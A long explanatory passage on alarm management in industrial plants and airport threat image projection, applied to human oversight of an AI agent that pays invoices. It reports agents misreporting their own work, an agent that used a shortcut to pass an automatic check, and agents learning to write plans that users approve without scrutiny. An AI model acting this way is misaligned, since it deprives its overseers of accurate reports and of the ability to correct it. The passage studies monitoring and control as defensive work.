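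### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. For several hours the operators tried to keep the plant running while liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into a line not designed for it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident.

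In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE found that the refinery had too many alarms and prioritized them poorly. The displays also gave no clear overview of the process. For example, they did not compare the amount of liquid entering and leaving each part of the plant, which could have exposed the false valve reading.

Operators at Buncefield received no warning, while those at Milford Haven received far more warnings than they could use. According to *Cause for alarm*, an article in Offshore Engineer, operators flooded with alarms effectively abandon the system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. Users of coding agents may do something similar after 50 permission prompts, although alarms in a plant arrive much faster.

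According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE concluded in 1997 that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from others, that they should not get more alarms than they can monitor, and that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on how operators respond. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) gives the results of a survey of chemical and power plants that HSE commissioned. The research for HSE found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable.

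### What the alarm standards require

Three documents guide the design of alarm systems. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 with input from HSE. *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (Plant & Works Engineering, 2024) reports that the guide's fourth edition, from 2024, added material on remote sites. The International Society of Automation issued the American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. IEC 62682 is the corresponding international standard.

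ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal that tells the operator about a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". This excludes messages that require no response, though they may still be useful. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that each alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out.

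Plants apply these rules through a review called alarm rationalization. A team goes through the possible alarms and records what each one is for, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody responds, and how urgent it is. By this standard, an agent's message that an invoice has no matching order and is due on Friday could be an alarm if the owner knows whether to approve the invoice or call the supplier. The message "Completed with warnings" would not qualify because it calls for no particular response.

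The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects benchmarks from the three documents. A stale alarm is one that has stayed active for a long time, such as 24 hours.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator console in ten minutes, normal operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
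| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

An alarm flood typically begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. At Milford Haven, about 250 arrived in ten minutes. At the target rate for normal operation, an operator would receive 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, three or four of them high priority.

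Real plants can be far from these figures. Offshore Engineer reports that the control system on one oil platform had more than 10,000 separate alarms. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an undergraduate dissertation, found that the share of alarms marked high priority at two companies was five to six times the recommended level. If too many alarms have high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide which to deal with first.

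### How good is the evidence for the benchmarks?

The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based largely on a judgment about how long an operator needs to handle an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre says an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. This is plausible, but some alarms need only a few seconds and others need an hour. The magazine Chemical Engineering calls the published targets a reasonable starting point and says more research on operators is needed to validate them.

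*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) reports an experiment in which people had to pick out target alarms from a stream of others. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. How fast the alarms arrived affected how many targets people detected, but the share of targets did not.

This result supports limiting how fast alarms arrive, but it does not establish where the limit should be, because even the slowest condition produced 75 alarms in ten minutes, far more than the benchmarks allow. It also differs from the search experiments, in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Recognizing an alarm message may be a different task from finding a tool in a cluttered picture.

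Stanton and colleagues also warn that reducing alarms can deprive operators of information. They recommend defining alarms better and presenting them more clearly instead of blocking alarms that have already gone off. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Slaugenhaupt argues that good alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a particular number. A plant could remove an alarm that its operators need and still meet all its targets for alarm rates.

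### What a quiet control room can mean

When no alarm sounds, the plant may be healthy, but someone may also have suppressed the alarm, or the instrument that triggers it may have failed.

A suppressed alarm does not alert the operator even when its condition is true. "Shelving" is temporary suppression, in which an operator hides a nuisance alarm and the system later restores it, for example after a time limit. Without a limit, an alarm can stay silenced after the reason for silencing it has passed, as the Royal Majesty's depth alarm did.

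A standing alarm, one whose condition persists, can hide a new problem. A warning light that has been on since Tuesday may look no different if the situation gets worse on Thursday. The benchmarks therefore limit stale alarms as well as new ones. An agent's daily message that "three invoices need attention" could hide a new problem in the same way if the owner stops checking whether they are the same three.

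Plants use several methods to reveal a dead instrument. Some safety circuits carry a current while everything is normal and trip when it stops, so a broken wire causes a spurious trip instead of a hidden failure. Similarly, many measuring instruments send 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest, so a current of zero indicates a fault. Wu did much the same in software when he made his diagnostic tools record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

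These methods detect a lost signal, but not every fault. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* notes that TAV's switches normally worked in a "de-energise" mode, in which a loss of power triggers the alarm. That mode would not have revealed a lowered test lever, which disabled the switch without breaking the circuit. A check for lost signals would also have missed the stuck gauge, because it was still sending a believable reading.

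To detect a believable but false reading, plant operators need something to compare it with. The screen for Tank 912 showed no increase in level during the two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. According to the Competent Authority, the pipeline to the tank was delivering at least 550 cubic meters an hour before the explosion. At that rate, it would have added about 1,400 cubic meters while the gauge was stuck, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

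The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. A paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that the installed system already had a similar function. Operators could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system could warn them if the level did not follow it. But this function does not appear to have been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it properly.

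Alarm systems that work well at first can also deteriorate as sensors and operating conditions change. ISA therefore recommends monitoring them continuously, regularly comparing their performance with targets, and auditing how people manage them. Auditors at the Buncefield site had checked whether procedures existed, but not whether staff followed them or whether the procedures worked.

### What carries over to agents

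The requirement that each alarm have a defined response applies equally well to an agent's messages. The numerical benchmarks apply less well, because they are meant for operators in central control rooms, whose job includes responding to alarms. An owner who received a message every ten minutes would have little time left to run the firm. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the benchmarks.

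The proof-test formula suits tasks that the agent rarely has to perform. Vatn explains that engineers use the chance of failure on demand for devices that rarely have to act. For a device in frequent or continuous use, they measure dangerous failures per hour, because a demand will probably arrive before anyone can repair the device. An agent that pays ten invoices a day is in frequent use. If it stops paying on Monday morning, it will miss an invoice that day, and a test on Friday can only limit how many more it misses.

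But suppose the agent also has to warn the owner whenever a supplier's bank details change. This might happen only a few times a year, so silence is normal and the owner can learn little from it about whether the warning still works. Here the agent is like the switch at the top of the tank, and regular tests would shorten the time a broken warning goes unnoticed.

Even for this task, the failure rate may not stay constant. A plant can estimate *λ* from the records of many similar switches doing the same job, but an agent's provider may replace the underlying model, or a supplier may start sending invoices in a new format. A year of successful tests with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. Plants face a milder version of this problem when they replace equipment. They are supposed to review the consequences of each change first, but nobody did so when Buncefield installed its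 new switch in 2004.

An agent is also harder to test because the demands on it can take more forms. The switch only has to detect fuel reaching a certain height, which a lever can simulate fairly well. A change of bank details could arrive in an email, a scanned letter or a footnote to an invoice, and an agent that recognizes one might miss another. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. The Norwegian PDS method adds a term for systematic failures that exist regardless of how often anyone tests.

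Such a term can have a large effect. Suppose the agent's warning stops working completely twice a year on average, and the owner tests it with a typed email. Suppose also that 10% of real changes arrive as scanned letters, which the agent can never read.

```
chance of missing a change  ≈  10% + 90% × λT/2

weekly test:   10% + 90% × (2 × 1/52) / 2   =  11.7%
daily test:    10% + 90% × (2 × 1/365) / 2  =  10.2%
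```

Running the test daily instead of weekly barely helps, because the test never includes a scanned letter. A weekly test that included one would reveal the problem the first time the owner ran it.

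## Ways to make inaction visible and wrong actions easier to catch

Some safeguards make a skipped invoice visible. Others correct the owner's estimate of how often the agent fails, or direct the owner's limited checking time to the riskiest payments. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards with agents, so much of the evidence comes from airport security and laboratory search tasks.

### What a heartbeat can show

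A heartbeat, the regular "I AM ALIVE" message that Gray recommended, is a simple safeguard against a job that never starts. The invoice agent's computer could send a signal to an outside service at the end of each nightly run. If the signal is due by 6:00 a.m. and has not arrived by 6:30, the service texts the owner. The owner then learns of a stalled agent within about a day, instead of when a supplier complains.

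The service has to run on another computer, because a sleeping computer cannot report that it is asleep. It should contact the owner only when a signal is missing. If it sent a message every morning to confirm that all was well, the owner would have to notice when one didn't arrive.

A heartbeat's value depends on what triggers it.

| What triggers the signal | What the signal shows | What it can miss |
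|---|---|---|
| The scheduler starts the job | The computer is on and the schedule works | An agent that crashes on the first invoice |
| The agent's run ends without an error | The run finished | A run that skipped an invoice |
| A separate program finds a payment or a stated reason for every invoice | Every invoice is accounted for | A payment to the wrong account |

On the day the agent paid nine out of ten invoices, the first two signals would have arrived on time, but the third would have been missing because it depends on the results of the work.

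### Comparing the results with an outside record

A result report compares what the agent should have done with what it did. Every invoice must end up in one of a few categories, so the numbers have to add up:

```
received  =  paid  +  held for a question  +  rejected  +  not done
   10     =   9    +          0            +     0      +     1
```

The "not done" entry should name the invoice, the reason if there is one, and the due date. An ordinary program should use subtraction to calculate how many invoices were not done, because an agent that overlooked an invoice can't be expected to list it.

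The other numbers need to come from outside the agent too. If the accounting system returns only half the unpaid invoices, a report based on the agent's own count will still balance. A program that counts the invoices in the firm's mailbox and the payments on the bank statement would find the gap. To catch a bill that never arrived, the program would also need a list of the bills the firm expects each month.

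A count cannot reveal a payment to the wrong supplier, so the program also has to compare each account number with the one on file. The agent should not be able to edit the number on file, because one mistake could then change both numbers and they would still match, much as the Royal Majesty's chart matched its faulty GPS.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for an outside record. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Raw logs are better evidence but can be too long to read. In one test Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while trying to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east.

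*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing agents' summaries with their raw logs. This could expose a false claim that an agent had paid an invoice. But if the agent never opened the invoice, it may be missing from both the log and the summary.

An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where a team tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. Similarly, an invoice agent that copied last month's amount instead of reading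 the new bill would be right until a price changed.

A researcher at the laboratory also described how labels can shift by one video frame when data move between two programming languages, because one numbers items from zero and the other from one. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. His usual quick check is whether a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. This can show that the agent plotted the wrong data, but it misses the one-frame shift because the legs still alternate when every label is off by the same amount.

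### Showing the owner a measured failure rate

Software could show the owner the result of these comparisons, such as "50 invoices checked, two unpaid". The owner would then no longer have to estimate the failure rate from the problems they happened to learn about. But an accurate figure may not be enough to make people check, since the students in Skitka's simulator study missed events even though they underrated their automated aid.

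A measured rate also says little about rare failures. If an owner checks *n* payments at random and finds nothing wrong, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies:

```
(1 − p)^n  =  5%
p          ≈  3 / n

60 clean checks:      p ≈ 5%
3,000 clean checks:   p ≈ 0.1%
```

If the owner checks 60 payments and finds none wrong, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as 5%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 payments are wrong, the owner would have to check about 3,000 without finding a wrong one, which at ten payments a day means checking every payment for 300 days. A display that reads "0 wrong payments found" would therefore be too reassuring unless it also showed the range of possible rates.

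### Threat image projection at airports

Planting faults is a way to measure how well someone checks without waiting for real faults. Airports have long done this because their security screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun. In threat image projection, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

1. The software typically adds a prerecorded threat to between 1% and 4% of the images.
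2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a projected one.
3. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. If it was not, staff inspect the bag further.
4. The system records whether the screener found each projected threat. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few must take more training and pass a test.

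*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million projected threats, shown over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the projected threats predicted how well they did in the covert tests.

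A screener's score becomes useful only after many projections. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, but only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of the threats. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a person's job, which takes about 170 projections by their formula. They also cite a 2017 study that found a modest correlation between projection scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

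Projected threats can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats in bags and 65% for threats among loose items in trays. Such images are probably easier to spot than real threats, so the scores are likely to overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

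One of these flaws seems to matter little. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners and found that a threat was easier to spot if it lay at an odd angle to the items around it. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate does not cover implausible scenes, such as the gun on the purse.

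### Do planted faults help people find real ones?

The airport data show that planted threats can measure screeners' performance, but there was no comparison group working without them, so we can't tell whether they also improve it. Laboratory experiments have tested this effect more directly.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, of which 2% contained a target. At intervals, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a target and people learned whether their answers were right. With these bursts, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also raised more false alarms. Two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who look for cancer cells, found that bursts improved people's ability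 to tell targets from everything else. The effect of a burst lasts only a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second opinion. Their participants, mostly students, looked for simulated tumors. In one arrangement, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images that all contained a tumor. The extra images raised the share with a tumor from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people given the extra images probably found more tumors, but their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. They were no better at telling tumors from healthy tissue, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

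Planted faults probably also need to resemble the real ones. In other work by Wolfe's group, people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently. But showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. So planting skipped invoices might do little to help an owner notice a wrong account number.

Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people get it. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, does not support using feedback to help people find rare fakes. Constant feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets worked because it led people to expect more targets. Software that plants faults in an agent's work might therefore do best to reveal the planted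 faults without confirming every good payment.

### Planting faults in live agent work

Airport projection is safe because it changes only the picture of the bag. Likewise, the dangerous command shown on screen in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers could not run. Software for the invoice agent could similarly show a false account number on the review screen while keeping the real payment on hold. After the owner responds, it would reveal the test, show the correct record for a second look, and only then release the payment. Putting the false number in the actual payment instructions would send money to the wrong account whenever the owner missed it.

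*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors in agents' output but does not test the idea. If someone misses a planted error, their employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their score on planted errors instead of their oversight.

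The paper also suggests giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether they report that they cannot do them. A firm could send its agent an invoice from an invented supplier, with no matching order and with payment directed to a second bank account the firm owns. The agent should hold the invoice and report it. If it pays by mistake, the money stays within the firm.

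Planted faults can cause harm even when they don't misdirect any money. An owner might phone a supplier about a planted discrepancy or, after seeing many tests, dismiss a real wrong payment as another test. If the software crashes during a test, a false number could remain in the records. The firm would need a separate list of planted faults and a rule that no payment goes out until the software has removed them all.

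If these risks are manageable, planted faults can supply the notice rate that an owner needs to correct an estimate:

```
planted faults found:     15 of 20      =  75%
real faults found:        6
estimated real faults:    6 / 75%       =  8
```

The correction works only if real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones. If the owner notices only half of the real faults, there were 12. Planted faults that are too easy to notice would therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is.

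If the software changes 3% of a single owner's ten payments a day, it takes about 11 months to plant 100 faults. If the owner finds 80 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The software should also record whether the owner opened the review screen, because someone who never looks needs a different remedy from someone who looks and misses the fault.

### Random samples and irreversible actions

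An owner who cannot check everything can check a random sample. If the owner reviews 10% of payments and always recognizes a wrong one, each wrong payment has a 10% chance of being caught.

```
average number of wrong payments, up to
and including the first one caught          =  1 / 10%   =  10
chance that the first ten all go unnoticed  =  0.9^10    ≈  35%
```

If the agent made one wrong payment every 100 days, the owner would wait an average of 1,000 days to catch the first. The wait would double if the owner recognized only half of the wrong payments in the sample.

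Sampling is much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. If the agent skips 4% of invoices, an owner who checks one random invoice a day will find a skipped one after 25 days on average. The share of skipped invoices in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But the owner has to draw the sample from the invoices that arrived, because a sample of payments would never include a skipped invoice.

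Another approach is to review the actions that are hardest to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible. By this standard, the owner would have to review every payment the invoice agent makes, which would remove much of the agent's benefit. The owner could instead review only payments to new or changed accounts. Suppose these make up 2% of all payments but include 80% of the wrong ones. The table assumes that the agent makes ten payments a day, that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and that the owner catches every wrong payment they review.

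| Payments the owner reviews | Reviews a year | Wrong payments caught a year | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10%, afterward | 365 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
| All, before they go out | 3,650 | 3.65 | 1,000 |
| New or changed accounts, before they go out | 73 | 2.92 | 25 |

Reviewing every payment catches ten times as many wrong ones as the random sample, but only because it takes ten times as many reviews. It also catches them before the money is sent. An inattentive reviewer would lose most of this advantage. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an owner who did no better would catch about one wrong payment every two years while reviewing 3,650 payments a year.

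The third rule makes better use of the owner's attention. Four percent of the payments under review would be wrong, instead of 0.1%, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. The rule would add about one prompt every five days. But it would miss a payment to the wrong supplier if that supplier was already on file. An automatic comparison of account numbers could catch that error without a prompt, and checking a small random sample of the other payments would show whether the rule was missing many errors.

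Prompts can also stall an unattended agent overnight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting it all for review at once. The invoice agent could prepare its payments overnight and hold them until nine. The firm would then have to decide whether to send the payments if the owner does not review them. Sending them may let a wrong payment through, while holding them would delay payment to ten suppliers.

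Inaction can also cause irreversible harm, as when the agent misses the deadline for the fire insurance premium and the building burns down the next day. A rule requiring approval before irreversible actions would not prevent this, because the agent never tries to act. The owner also needs a list of deadlines and an alert when one is close and the bill is unpaid.

### Three positions on oversight

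Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, argues for automated monitors that look for anomalies while an agent works, then stop the agent or alert a person. How much monitoring an agent needs would depend on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything.

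It acknowledges that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor could overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Its case for acting in real time is strongest for wrong payments, since the money may be gone by the next morning. To catch a skipped invoice, the monitor would also need a schedule of expected payments.

Passi and Singh put more weight on what people need in order to supervise an agent. They set out four conditions:

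- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the agent's actions, including the steps between the request and the result.
- **Control:** the user can limit the agent's tools, data and choices.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop or correct the agent in time.

They argue that developers concentrate on intervention, and to some extent control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is little use to an owner who can't tell when to press it. They want software to show a few signs that matter for the task, like the graph of the fly's legs, instead of everything the agent does. They also want employers to give overseers enough time and authority to do the job.

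The fly example supports their argument that checking results is not enough. But it comes from a laboratory whose job is to look for such errors. The fieldwork does not measure how often agents make them, or whether meeting the four conditions helps people catch more of them. For a payment, comparing the result with an independent record may be enough, because the owner cares mainly that the right company received the right amount.

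In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents, as companies now build them, wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user could approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer could count that approval as a success when training the next version. The agent would then learn to write plans that are easy to approve, and users would examine them even less.

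The paper's proposed remedies include asking users to record their own judgment before they see the agent's, having them regularly do the work without the agent, and separating the person who checks from the person who benefits. Someone who runs a firm alone cannot separate those roles. The paper argues from earlier research and does not test the feedback loop or the combined remedies. It also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that builds such systems could lose customers to one that does not.

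Both papers reject putting a person in the loop as a sufficient safeguard, but Passi is an author of both, so they are not independent. Partnership on AI's proposal also depends on people whenever the monitor passes a decision to them. The disagreement is mostly about what to improve first. For the invoice agent, an automatic comparison of account numbers seems the better first step because it doesn't require a person's sustained attention. Human judgment matters more when no record contains the right answer, as when a supplier bills for work it did badly.

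### Complacency about the monitor

A monitor is a warning system, so people can come to rely on its silence. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because it encourages complacency. A reliable monitor could have the same effect, since the drone pilots with a perfect aid also checked their gauges less.

A monitor is not necessarily harmful just because it leads the owner to check less. Suppose an owner catches 60% of wrong payments and 60% of skipped invoices. The firm then installs a monitor that blocks 89% of wrong payments, the same rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands, but does not look for skipped invoices. The owner checks less and now catches only 20% of what the monitor misses. Together, the owner and the monitor stop about 91% of wrong payments but catch only 20% of skipped invoices.

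| Failures missed in a year | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments, out of 3.65 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Skipped invoices, out of 146 | 58 | 117 |

The monitor more than makes up for the owner's reduced attention to wrong payments. Even if the owner stopped looking for them altogether, only 11% would get through. But the owner also misses twice as many skipped invoices, which the monitor isn't designed to catch. With these figures, the firm benefits overall only if a missed wrong payment costs more than about 51 times as much as a missed skipped invoice.

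These percentages are invented, and an owner might relax less, or relax only about wrong payments. Still, a safeguard against wrong action could make silent inaction harder to notice. The owner can avoid much of this harm by adding the automatic count of invoices before relying on the monitor.

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both read the supplier's name from the same bad scan, both may identify the wrong company. A second language model may be no better at recognizing false success, as Advani found with models that judged customer-service conversations. Comparing the payment with the bank's record of the account holder gives the monitor evidence that does not come from the agent.

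The monitor also needs tests because, like the agent, it can fail silently. A heartbeat can show that the monitor is running, but not that it catches errors. Wu's 67 empty checks also ran and passed every time. A better test is to send the monitor a harmless payment request with a wrong account number, at unpredictable times, and have a separate program alert the owner if the monitor lets it through.
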